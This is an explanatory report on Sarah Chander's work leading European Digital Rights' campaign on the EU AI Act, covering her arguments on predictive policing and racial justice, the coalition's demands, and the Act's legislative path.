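# Sarah Chander's AI policy work at European Digital Rights (EDRi)

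## Who is Sarah Chander, and what was her job at EDRi?

Sarah Chander is a campaigner for racial and migrant justice who led the work of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. She joined EDRi as a senior policy adviser in March 2020, a year before the first draft of the law, and stayed for most of the legislative process. She also coordinated a coalition of about 150 organisations that pressed for changes to the law. The AI Act was the first broad law on AI from any major legislature, and it covers systems that police forces, border agencies and welfare offices use on people. Chander thought lawmakers should judge the Act by how it affects those people, above all racialised people, meaning those whom others treat as belonging to a race and who are disadvantaged as a result. She now directs the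 Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, a small advocacy organisation she helped found.

### EDRi and the job of a policy adviser

EDRi was founded in 2002 and opened its Brussels office in 2009. The office had five staff in 2014, up from one three years earlier, according to a job advert from EDRi (2014). By April 2025 it had sixteen, going by the list in EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The wider network had more than fifty members and affiliates at the end of 2024, including the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association; noyb, a Vienna group that brings privacy cases against large companies; and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States. Most groups in the network are national and run their own campaigns. The members elect EDRi's president and most of its board.

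EDRi's *Who we are* divides the network's work into three fields: the power of companies and governments over public debate online; privacy and surveillance; and "just and open internet and technologies". AI comes mainly under the third because, EDRi says, technology built on AI and biometric data "can amplify social, racial and environmental injustices".

A policy adviser at an organisation like this is a lobbyist for a cause. Much of the work is on amendments to draft laws. The adviser reads the text clause by clause, works out whom each clause would leave unprotected, and writes alternative wording with a short justification. A campaign group cannot table amendments itself, so it has to find a member of the European Parliament who will, and then enough others to vote for them, while allied groups in the national capitals try to persuade their governments.

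In June 2026, EDRi advertised a job with Chander's old title. The duties included drafting position papers and amendment proposals, coordinating working groups, speaking to the press and leading coalitions. The job may have changed since she held it, but the list fits a farewell post for EDRi (2023) by Diego Naranjo, who headed the policy team until January 2024. He recalled late nights spent commenting on amendments and a lot of public speaking.

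Naranjo also wrote that the office worked with members every day, in dedicated working groups, on all the proposals it followed. EDRi's papers on AI therefore present positions that members helped shape, even if a single adviser wrote the text. Chander could go beyond those positions in interviews and her own articles.

### From anti-racism work to the AI file

Chander came to digital rights from outside the field. EDRi announced her appointment on 11 March 2020 in *Welcoming our new Senior Policy Advisor Sarah Chander!*, which lists a law degree from the University of Warwick and a master's in Migration, Mobility and Development from SOAS. She had worked on youth employment policy for the UK civil service and been active in movements against immigration detention.

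Chander came to EDRi from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), which lobbies the EU institutions on behalf of anti-racist groups. There she worked on discrimination law, hate crime and racial profiling. She also began to look at the technology that police and immigration authorities were buying, which she wrote about as "data racism". Claire Fernandez, EDRi's executive director at the time, had also worked at ENAR, as deputy director.

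The notice listed Chander's subjects as AI, discrimination, advertising technology (tracking people online to sell targeted adverts) and hate speech. EDRi also asked her to explore where its work overlapped with other social issues. There was no AI law yet, but three weeks earlier the European Commission had published a white paper with options for regulating AI and had opened a public consultation. EDRi responded to the consultation on 4 June 2020, less than three months after she arrived.

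In September 2021, five months after the Commission turned those options into a draft law, EDRi's *Our Team* page listed Chander as leading the policy work on AI "and specifically the EU's AI Regulation". Her colleague Jan Penfrat, who handled the laws on online platforms, had taken over advertising technology. Chander had also started working on technologies used in migration control and a project on "decolonising" the digital rights field.

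EDRi ran that project with the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights. The project examined whom the digital rights field served and how it could serve communities better, questions Chander also asked of governments. Nani Jansen Reventlow started the project, and Chander worked on it with Laurence Meyer and Joel Hide.

According to the same staff page, Ella Jakubowska led EDRi's campaign against biometric mass surveillance, which includes facial recognition in public places, and Chloé Berthélémy covered police cooperation and the EU's police and migration databases. Both subjects overlapped with the AI Act. Chander led EDRi's work on the Act as a whole, but she was not personally responsible for all of it, and the work on facial recognition is the clearest example.

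EDRi had also changed its account of her time at ENAR. The list of topics in the 2020 notice ended with "diversity and inclusion", but the 2021 page has "state racism" and police brutality instead. Her work at ENAR was already over, so the new wording eighteen months later shows that EDRi, or Chander herself, now wanted to put less stress on the prejudice of individuals and more on the conduct of public authorities.

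Chander still handled AI policy at EDRi in 2023, when the European AI & Society Fund, which funds civil society work on AI, spoke to her for its *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. Asked for her top priority, she said it was hard to choose, because she was both pressing for new protections and opposing changes that would weaken the draft law. Her example of such a change was a proposal to let companies decide whether their own systems counted as high-risk.

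### The AI Act: tiers, actors and timetable

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter rules for uses that lawmakers considered riskier. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a note by the law firm Kennedys, lists the categories as prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk.

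- **Prohibited practices** are the uses that Article 5 bans, in whole or in part. Social scoring is one: rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly for reasons unrelated to where the data came from, or out of proportion to what they did.
- **High-risk systems** are legal but carry special duties. Most of them are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits. Others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.
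- **Limited-risk systems** carry duties of openness. A chatbot's maker, for example, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

Most other uses of AI face almost no new duties. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots.

Campaigners fought over the lists because the rules for each use of AI depend mostly on which list it is on. For example, police may use predictive policing, which forecasts from data where crimes will happen or who will commit them, if it is listed in Annex III and the paperwork, testing and human oversight are in order, but they may not use it at all if it is listed in Article 5. The Annex III duties also no longer apply if a company can declare that its product falls outside the high-risk category, which was the change Chander spoke of in 2023.

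The Act places duties on two main actors. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer is the company or authority that uses the system on or around people. If a software firm sells a city's welfare office a system that helps decide who qualifies for a benefit, the firm is the provider and the office is the deployer. The firm must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that a human can oversee it. The office must follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge and watch for problems.

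The woman whose claim the system scores is an affected person, not a provider or deployer. An affected person is someone an AI system monitors, or about whom it makes or informs a decision. The 2021 draft called the deployer the "user", which most readers would take to mean somebody like her. It also put most of the duties on providers and gave affected persons no right to complain to an authority.

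Three institutions made the law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation and sends it to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the text and both must adopt it, as Bird & Bird's *AI Act 2.0* explains for a later set of proposals. Each first settles its own position. Their negotiators then work out a single text in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

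| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | The trilogue ends in a political deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

Campaigners had much more influence at some stages than at others. Parliament's committees debate and vote in public, and a group with good wording and a few sympathetic members can achieve a lot there. The governments' officials do most of their work on a text in private, and the interior ministries that run police and border forces have a strong influence on it. In a trilogue, outsiders depend on leaks and on contacts who are still willing to talk to them. A demand could therefore be adopted by Parliament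 in June and dropped from the text by December.

According to the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, the provisions were to take effect in stages between six and 36 months after entry into force, with the rules on high-risk systems due on 2 August 2026, though amendments the Commission proposed in 2025 were meant to delay those rules.

### Equinox

For much of this time, Chander was also building a second organisation, Equinox. It already had an adviser and board member in 2020, and it published its first major report on 18 March 2021, a year after she started at EDRi. Equinox's press release for the report, *People of colour-led initiative asks Brussels to 'fundamentally rethink' approach* (2021), quotes her as co-founder and describes Equinox as a coalition of racial and social justice leaders, activists and organisers who wanted to influence EU law and policy.

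The founders' immediate aim, set out in Equinox's *Community Agreement* (2021), was to shape how the Commission carried out the EU's anti-racism action plan and to make sure that the communities it concerned took part. The report also called for a review of how all major EU policy, including migration, security, climate and digital policy, affected racial justice. Chander's co-founders included Alfiaz Vaiya, who had been the first coordinator of the European Parliament's cross-party group on anti-racism and diversity.

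For about three years, she spoke publicly for both EDRi and Equinox. In the 2023 interview, she mentioned Equinox as work she did outside EDRi. She was speaking for Equinox when she said in the 2021 press release that EU institutions kept racial justice activists "on a tight leash", and EDRi's members had not endorsed that statement.

She left EDRi between that interview and early April 2024, when she was already at Equinox. EDRi's annual report for 2024 covers that year's staff changes, including Naranjo's departure in January, but does not mention hers. She may have left before 2024 began, or the summary may be incomplete. She worked at EDRi from the Commission's first consultation on AI until at least the year of the political deal. The EU's gender equality institute, EIGE, listed her as Equinox's director at a forum later in 2024.

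She still held that post in April 2026, when Equinox described her as coordinating the team's advocacy, movement building and organisational structures. Equinox has broadened its work since 2021 and now presents itself as a queer, feminist, racial justice organisation that wants to move money and policy away from policing and border control and towards "societies of care". It still works on technology, and runs a coalition on computing infrastructure with the Institute for Technology in the Public Interest. According to Tech Policy Press, Chander also co-leads #ProtectNotSurveil, an alliance of digital rights, migrant rights and racial justice groups that opposes surveillance technology in EU policy, especially on migration. At EDRi, the AI brief has passed to Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun, whom EDRi's *Our Team* page listed as covering both AI and climate justice by July 2026.

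## Why did she treat AI regulation as a question of power and racial justice?

Chander thought an AI system adds to the power of the institution that uses it. If the institution treats racialised people worse than others, a better-built system will not change that, and a law that only requires better-built systems will leave the harm in place. She made this argument between 2020 and 2023 in op-eds, interviews and blog posts, most often about predictive policing.

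Chander's argument starts from structural racism, meaning racial disadvantage that institutions produce in their normal working, whether or not anyone intends it. In ENAR's *Data racism*, early in 2020 and shortly before she moved to EDRi, she described systems that either target migrants and people of colour or affect them disproportionately. She wrote that surveillance and profiling were old, but that technology now made them look neutral. An officer who stops a boy because software gave the boy a high score can point to the software, whereas stopping him for his skin colour risks an accusation of prejudice.

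### What police records measure

One of her regular examples was the Gangs Matrix, a London police database that scored suspected gang members by risk. EDRi's *Why EU needs to be wary that AI will increase racial profiling* (2021), an article by Chander and Fieke Jansen of the Mozilla Foundation, cites Amnesty's finding that 78 percent of the people on it in 2017 were Black, while Black people committed 29 percent of gang-related crimes. The indicators included a person's earlier stops and searches, his acquaintances and the music he listened to. A young man whom the police often stopped therefore got a higher score, which gave them a reason to stop him again. Chander and Jansen concluded that such data reflects "patterns of policing, not crime". The 29 percent presumably comes from police records too, so it is an imperfect measure of offending, but the share of Black people on the Matrix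 was still far higher.

The Dutch Crime Anticipation System uses crime statistics and data on income and living conditions to predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. EDRi's *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), a briefing for the Commission, says that removing race from the data does not eliminate racial bias, because postcodes can stand in for race. It also counts lists and databases of suspects as predictive policing, so some of Chander's examples are better evidence about police data than about AI.

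### An illustration: two districts with equal offending

In an invented example, people commit 1,000 offences a year in each of two districts, North and South. The police send 60 patrols to North and 40 to South, and each patrol records five offences, so the records show 300 offences in North and 200 in South. The police assign the next year's patrols in proportion to these records, so North, with 60 percent of the recorded offences, gets 60 patrols again.

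If *p* is North's share of patrols and *c* is the number of offences in each district, North's share of the records is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*c*), which equals *p* because the number of offences cancels out. If the police had started with an 80/20 split, the records would have matched that split too. An offence has a 30 percent chance of being recorded in North and a 20 percent chance in South, even though nobody in the second year has made a prejudiced decision.

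The gap stays the same in this version. It grows if the forecasting method exaggerates differences, for example by allocating patrols in proportion to the square of each district's record count. It shrinks if victims in each district report another 400 offences, whatever the patrols do.

| North's share of patrols | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the records | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
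| Patrols follow the records squared | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Records include victims' reports | 60% | 54% | 51% | 51% |

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency ran a similar simulation, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises. In it, two neighbourhoods had equal crime, but police were split 20/80 between them. A simple probabilistic model kept the split, while an AI model gradually widened it.

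The illustration supports the first part of Chander's claim, that past inequality can persist through the data. It also shows that outside information can correct the error, but in practice people report crime unevenly. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts built on victims' reports still missed hotspots in districts where people reported less.

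Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing. They compared PredPol, a crime forecasting method, with hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever crime has recently clustered. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five of eight set-ups and was the most accurate in seven. The researchers warn that its bias grew faster, although on one measure a hot-spot method worsened fastest in most set-ups. In some runs, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods.

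A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after years of use, and the analysts may have had the same bias as the software. Taken together, the research supports Chander's view that the software isn't neutral, but it provides much weaker evidence that the software is worse than what it replaces.

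Defenders of these tools can say that police officers are biased too, and that a model can be inspected in ways an officer's hunches cannot. Chander came closest to an answer in EDRi's *Down with (discriminating) systems* (2020), where she wrote that AI could worsen racism on a larger scale, and more opaquely, than human discrimination does. Her point about scale is a good one, since one model can score a whole city. How opaque a model is depends on who can get access to it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reporters investigating a welfare model in Amsterdam obtained several versions of it and data on how it had scored real applicants. That is more than anyone could get from a case worker's memory, but the reporters needed a public records request to get it. Chander does not seem to have directly answered the argument that models are easier to inspect than people.

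### De-biasing or a ban

De-biasing means changing a system's data or method so that its errors or outcomes differ less between groups. In spring 2021, Chander told the interviewer Angela Chen, in *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, that no such change could stop predictive policing from discriminating, because the police would still use it in an unequal society. She wanted predictive policing banned. Two years later, she told the European AI & Society Fund that systems that worked perfectly would be "more efficient instruments of discrimination and control".

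Suppose that North really does have 60 percent of the offending, and that the records and patrols accurately reflect this. There would be no statistical error left to remove, but Chander would still object, partly because of which crimes the police choose to forecast. A system that forecast tax fraud would send investigators to other addresses, but she and Jansen noted that these tools mostly cover burglary, theft and anti-social behaviour, which people associate with poor and migrant communities.

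Her other reason was that more patrols mean more encounters with the police, which carry a greater risk of arrest or violence for racialised people. Accurate crime data cannot settle whether 60 patrols harm or protect North, because that depends on how officers behave there and on what else the city could do with the money. This part of her claim rests on a judgement about policing, and someone who trusts the police more could reject it while accepting everything she said about feedback loops.

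People in North would also be more likely to be victims of crime. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) says the promise of predictive policing is fewer victims and better use of limited resources, but warns that the reality is more complicated. A ban gives up whatever part of that promise is real. In her 2023 op-ed *Unchecked AI will lead us to a police state*, Chander answered governments that wanted more tools against crime by asking who protects people from the police. She pointed to the Top-600, a Dutch list of potential violent offenders on which investigators had found that Moroccan and Surinamese suspects were overrepresented. That is a reason to distrust the list, but she did not weigh its harms against the crimes it might prevent. In her article for ENAR, she had complained of "under-protection" as well as over-policing, so fewer patrols could not have been her whole answer.

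Chander argued for bans mainly in policing, migration control and mass surveillance, where she thought the purpose or the setting made the harm unavoidable. She told Chen that she had not researched every high-risk use and that safeguards might fix some of them. In *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021), published the day after the Commission's draft, she accepted that developers could predict and prevent some biases. She had already written in *Technology has codified structural racism* (2020) that discriminatory technologies would "not be fixed" without clear legal limits. Santa Cruz and New Orleans had banned predictive policing by the time the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) quoted her on the subject.

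EDRi commissioned a study of de-biasing from two researchers at Delft University of Technology. In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses (2021) point out that a model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. If the police rearrest people in one group more often than in another, for example, an imperfect risk score generally cannot indicate the same chance of rearrest for both groups and also wrongly flag the same share of each. Someone has to choose which definition to use, and de-biasing leaves that choice to the company. Balayn and Gürses still accept de-biasing for narrow uses that suit it. In her foreword, Chander put more weight on structural discrimination, which she considered the source of most harm to marginalised groups, and warned that a focus on de-biasing could encourage wider use of harmful systems. EDRi stated that the study did not represent its own position.

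Amsterdam has since tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, called Smart Check. The Dutch government's algorithm register lists fairness among the pilot's advantages and notes that the city analysed the model for bias by age, country of birth and nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city corrected an ethnic bias in early tests, brought in academics and consulted welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. In the pilot, the model was still biased and no more effective than case workers, so the city dropped it. This supports Chander's doubts about technical fixes, but the city found the bias by measuring it and stopped without a ban. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

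De-biasing can also overshoot and reverse a disparity. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) replaced 30 percent of the Baltimore crime records in a simulation with synthetic records drawn equally from each racial group. Before the change, the simulated police detected 3.4 percent of crimes assigned to Black residents and 6.7 percent of those assigned to White residents. Afterwards, the figures were 4.9 and 1.6 percent. The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because its starting ratios for the same city and year vary enormously between experiments.

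### "Trustworthy AI" and the push for wider use

The Commission said it wanted AI to be "trustworthy". Chander told the European AI & Society Fund that this language was part of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt ethical terms to steer the debate about regulation. Once lawmakers accept that the right fixes will make any system trustworthy, they stop asking whether anyone should use it. She also placed AI within "racial capitalism", the idea that economic exploitation and racial hierarchy sustain each other. Her case against predictive policing does not depend on this much larger claim. Talk of trust also does not always rule out bans, since the Commission's draft contained both.

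She thought the Commission had a stake in how AI was regulated. In February 2020 it had made it an objective for public bodies to adopt AI, and between 2016 and 2019 the EU spent over €4 million on iBorderCtrl, which tried to detect lies from travellers' faces. Chander told Chen that wider use of AI should not be a goal in itself, and that governments should adopt it only as far as it benefits people and respects human rights. She saw promoting AI in general mainly as a way to expand private companies' role in the public sector.

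Technology companies warned that heavy regulatory duties would slow innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed for The Parliament Magazine, Chander (2021) replied that they were setting technological progress against social progress, when innovation should be judged by whether it improves people's lives. This answers a company selling a discriminatory product, but not a small firm whose harmless product falls under the same rules. She did not discuss what compliance would cost such a firm.

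### Her criticism of the 2021 draft

Chander called the Commission's draft a "mixed bag". It was stronger on fundamental rights than many had expected. The Commission had conceded that some AI was too harmful to allow when it proposed banning social scoring and some police uses of biometrics. But the ban on live facial recognition in public had wide exceptions for the police and did not cover companies or other parts of government.

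Her deeper objection, she told Chen, was that the draft set out what providers owed to the companies and authorities that bought their systems. She wanted rules governing the relationship between those institutions and the people they used the systems on. Someone the police had wrongly profiled would find very little in the law about her rights.

Developers of most high-risk systems would check for themselves whether they complied. Chander thought that calling a system high-risk made sense only if someone outside the company examined it. She and Jansen also argued that weak duties could be worse than a gap in the law, because they would give police forces and vendors a clear route to using predictive policing. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* (2025) later found such systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, which fits the worry that regulation and use can coexist.

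She also objected that the Commission had written the list of high-risk uses and would alone decide how to change it. Parliament or the Council could have blocked a change, but the people affected had no part in the process, and Chander expected this to become one of the main battles over the law. The Act as passed kept the draft's emphasis on product rules. In a thesis, Deman (2026) describes it as a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical matter and leaves discrimination to existing equality law.

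### Migration control as a double standard

By April 2023, negotiators in the European Parliament were ready to ban predictive policing and some uses of facial recognition, but not the uses of AI in migration that Chander wanted to stop. In *As AI Act vote nears*, Chander and Alyna Smith, deputy director of PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, called this kind of exception racism. They argued that the EU kept passing laws to protect fundamental rights and then set those standards aside at its borders. They cited a plan to put the facial images of asylum seekers, including children as young as six, into an EU database.

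Chander and Smith argued that border control can discriminate by race even if a government says it only needs to distinguish citizens from foreigners, because officials often use skin colour as a sign of immigration status. Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden could take fingerprints on the street to check whether someone was in the country legally, so racialised citizens would face more stops as well. The argument is convincing for street checks, but less so for software that forecasts how many people will arrive, which a government could use to prepare shelter or to turn people away.

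They wanted to ban discriminatory profiling in migration procedures and forecasts used for pushbacks, in which border guards force people back without hearing their asylum claims. For handheld devices that identify people by their faces or fingerprints, they asked only that they be classified as high-risk.

### Power within digital rights

Chander also thought digital rights groups had misunderstood the problem. *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (Meyer and Chander, 2021) reported activists' complaints that some groups treated injustice as a technical issue with a technical solution. For many communities, the first digital rights problem was access to a device, or to the electricity to run it.

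The draft programme that followed came from two years of work with 30 participants, and neither EDRi nor the Digital Freedom Fund formally adopted it. In *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe*, Meyer and Chander (2023) used "decolonising" to mean changing structures that they traced to colonial rule, including who controls money and who makes decisions. They proposed paying people from affected communities for research, giving them a say over grants, and holding a summer school where racial and economic justice groups would set the agenda for digital rights work. They counted shared decision-making and ways to hold organisations to account among the signs of progress, but admitted that they still needed a fuller way to measure it. Weaving Liberation, an organisation hosted by the Digital Freedom Fund, started in 2024 to carry out the programme.

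## How did she coordinate civil society, and what did the coalition ask for?

EDRi began building a coalition around the AI Act in 2020, before the Commission had published a draft, as Chander recalled in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. A core group of about ten organisations, led by Chander, analysed each version of the text and wrote common positions that a much wider circle signed. In April 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decision-making, published the coalition's verdict on the law, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024). In it, the members thanked Chander for "her leadership of this group in the last three years", which is the best direct evidence of her role.

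Members of the core group led on the subjects they knew. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi led on biometrics, supported by the 80 groups in the Reclaim Your Face campaign. Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, led on predictive policing. PICUM led on migration with Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. The European Disability Forum and ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, also helped draft the main statement. This is probably why accessibility and standards each got their own section. Eight of the ten organisations that drafted that statement in November 2021 were still drafting for the coalition in July 2023.

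In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi called the coalition the biggest win so far. She said Access Now put so much into joint work because its Brussels team was tiny compared with the number of people working on the same issues for companies, governments and the EU institutions. She thought fundamental rights could only prevail if the groups spoke with one voice.

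### The call for red lines

The coalition sent its first joint letter to six commissioners on 12 January 2021, three months before the draft law. EDRi kept the list of signatories in a shared online document and gave organisations until 5 p.m. on 7 January to sign, according to a reposted copy of its sign-on call, *Open letter to the European Commission calling for clear regulatory red lines*. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) lists 61 other signatories, including Human Rights Watch, the European Evangelical Alliance and a union of app drivers; three more organisations signed later.

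EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) took a tougher position on migration than the text EDRi had circulated for signatures. In the earlier text, the demand was for the "strongest conditions possible" on AI at the border. In the final version, the groups wanted a ban or moratorium until independent assessors had checked the technology against human rights standards. They also wanted to ban predictive policing and any indiscriminate use of biometrics in public that could lead to mass surveillance. They asked for legal limits for welfare systems and for risk scores in criminal justice, but didn't say what the limits should be. They also wanted the Commission to involve marginalised communities in making AI law.

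The Commission's 2020 white paper contained no bans, while its April 2021 draft contained four. EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses* treats the change as evidence of the network's influence and quotes a member of Commissioner Vestager's cabinet on the impact of campaign groups. This testimony is useful, but the Commission was hearing similar concerns from others, including the European Parliament, which had already warned that predictive policing could lead to "grave misuse".

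### The nine demands of November 2021

The coalition's main statement followed on 30 November 2021. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) gives the full text with 114 signatories. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts 120 and the coalition's later papers count 123, probably because groups kept signing. The signatories asked Parliament and the national governments for nine things.

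The coalition began with the lists of risky uses. Under the draft, the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within eight existing areas, and it could not extend the list of bans. The coalition wanted the same update procedure for every list, with written criteria. It also wanted Annex III to cover healthcare, insurance and forecasts of migration. Chander had complained that the draft gave the people affected no part in the updates, but the coalition's proposal would not have given them one either.

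The second demand was for more bans, with fewer exceptions. The coalition wanted to replace the draft's partial ban on live facial recognition with one on all remote biometric identification in public places, meaning any system that identifies people at a distance by their face or body. The ban would bind companies as well as the police, and would cover recordings as well as live video. The coalition also wanted to ban social scoring by private companies. For manipulative systems, it wanted to drop the requirement to prove physical or psychological harm, because it considered the loss of autonomy a harm in itself. It then proposed bans on five further practices:

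- emotion recognition, which claims to read people's feelings from their faces, voices or bodies;
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity or gender identity, or tracks and judges them in public;
- "AI physiognomy", which infers personality, politics or religion from data about the body;
- predictions, profiles and risk scores that police or criminal justice authorities use to forecast crime;
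- profiling in immigration enforcement that restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures unfair.

The ban on immigration profiling was narrower than the one on crime prediction, because someone would have to show that the profiling had restricted asylum rights or made a procedure unfair.

Three more demands concerned deployers' duties to the people they use AI on. For example, if a welfare office bought software to score benefit claims, under the draft the software firm would list its product in a public EU database, but the office would not list its use of it. A claimant could not learn from the database that her city used the software, and the office would not have to tell her.

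Under the coalition's version, the office would first write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who the system is likely to affect and how it could harm their rights. It would put the results in the database, along with where and why it used the software. It would have to tell the claimant that it was using AI and that she could ask for an explanation. If the system broke the rules, she could go to court, or a public interest organisation could file a complaint that the national authority would have to investigate.

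The coalition argued that deployers should have duties because much of the risk comes from how they use a system, which its developer cannot fully assess in advance. That is persuasive for a welfare office. But the coalition also wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on accessibility, the environment and the wider public interest, and proposed no lighter version for a small firm that buys a program to sort job applications. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told the news site Context in 2023 that the costs of complying with the Act could leave the market to large foreign companies.

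The demands on accessibility and the environment covered all AI systems, whatever their risk. The draft left accessibility for disabled people to voluntary codes, and the coalition wanted to make it compulsory, including for instruction manuals. It also wanted the public to see how much energy and other resources AI systems use and how much greenhouse gas they cause, including in training and in data centres. Both demands went against the design of the Act, which places almost no requirements on most AI systems.

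The eighth demand concerned technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. In Europe, private organisations largely dominated by industry write these standards. The coalition wanted to limit the standards to technical questions and leave decisions about bias to lawmakers. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a standard on bias has to cover both the technical question of how to measure a difference in error rates between two groups and the political question of how large a difference to accept.

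In its last demand, the coalition wanted to end an exemption for the EU's large migration databases, apply the Act to European systems that affect people abroad, and protect the data of disabled people under guardianship. It also wanted more enforcement staff, since the Commission expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time posts.

Over the next year and a half, the core group used the nine demands as a checklist. When Parliament's two lead committees published a draft report in April 2022, the coalition went through it amendment by amendment in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. The committees' negotiators had proposed a ban on predicting whether individuals would commit crimes, a right to complain, and a duty on public authorities to register the systems they used. The coalition welcomed these proposals but pointed out that police could still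 predict crime by neighbourhood, that private deployers would not have to register, and that the draft still did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### A separate group for migration

While the wider coalition was forming, Chander and her allies decided that AI in migration needed its own group. They built on *Technological Testing Grounds*, a study of border technology by Petra Molnar of the Refugee Law Lab in Canada. The group collected cases of harm, drafted amendments and lobbied. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told the European AI & Society Fund that at the end of 2021 the group had no fixed membership and met when needed. It became more organised partly because EU policymakers, and some people in the digital rights field, insisted that migration was not a digital rights issue. The group took the name #ProtectNotSurveil, and its website went live on 9 February 2023,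 according to Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*.

More organisations signed its main letter, from December 2022, than any of the coalition's other joint statements. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* lists 163 organisations and 29 individuals. Many of the organisations work directly with migrants, such as Samos Volunteers and the Movement of Asylum Seekers in Ireland. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab drafted the letter. They wanted to ban automated risk profiling of migrants, AI lie detectors, and facial recognition at borders and around detention centres. They also repeated the demand to end the exemption for EU migration databases, which were to hold more than 300 million records.

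The letter was stricter on forecasting than the 2021 statement, in which the coalition had asked only for migration forecasts to count as high-risk. The drafters now wanted to ban forecasts that governments use to stop people from reaching Europe, and to treat other migration forecasts as high-risk. But governments can use the same forecast both to stop people and for other purposes, and the drafters did not explain how a regulator would distinguish these uses.

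### What the groups agreed on, and what they didn't

When pressed to choose in a 2023 interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Chander put bans on predictive policing and on uses of AI in migration first. She said they would prevent harms felt specifically by racialised people, who are the most exposed to criminalisation and surveillance. In the same interview, Jakubowska put biometric surveillance first.

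Chander's public summaries of the coalition's demands were shorter than the full list. In Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*, she said the minimum was a full ban on biometric identification in public, a ban on predictive policing, impact assessments by deployers, and redress. She gave Context nearly the same list in May 2023, but with more transparency instead of impact assessments. She did not mention accessibility, the environment or technical standards in either.

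A broad coalition gains numbers and expertise. A member of Parliament may easily ignore one digital rights group, but find it harder to ignore disability organisations, trade unions and anti-poverty groups asking for the same amendment. However, all the members have to be able to sign the same text. According to a note under the November 2021 statement on EDRi's page, the text was a "baseline agreement", and some signatories had positions that were "more specific and extensive". The coalition also did not rank the statement's nine demands, so a negotiator could accept the easier ones, refuse the policing bans and still claim to have listened.

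Signing also didn't mean that groups agreed on which dangers mattered most. One signatory in 2021 was the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, told Context in 2023 that general-purpose systems should be regulated "at the source". In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) compares two organisations that were very active on the Act and finds a basic division between digital rights groups and newer, US-based groups concerned with existential risk. She argues that they competed to define what counts as a risk, and that one view was likely to win because civil society has so little room for influence in the EU. Chander's coalition was the main voice of the digital rights side, so treating its demands as the view of civil society as a whole is misleading.

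### Parliament's position and the trilogues

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Chander and Jakubowska called the position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". Parliament had voted to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition in several settings, and all live and most retrospective remote biometric identification in public. It had also kept the fundamental rights impact assessment. A last-minute attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to overturn the ban on biometric surveillance had failed.

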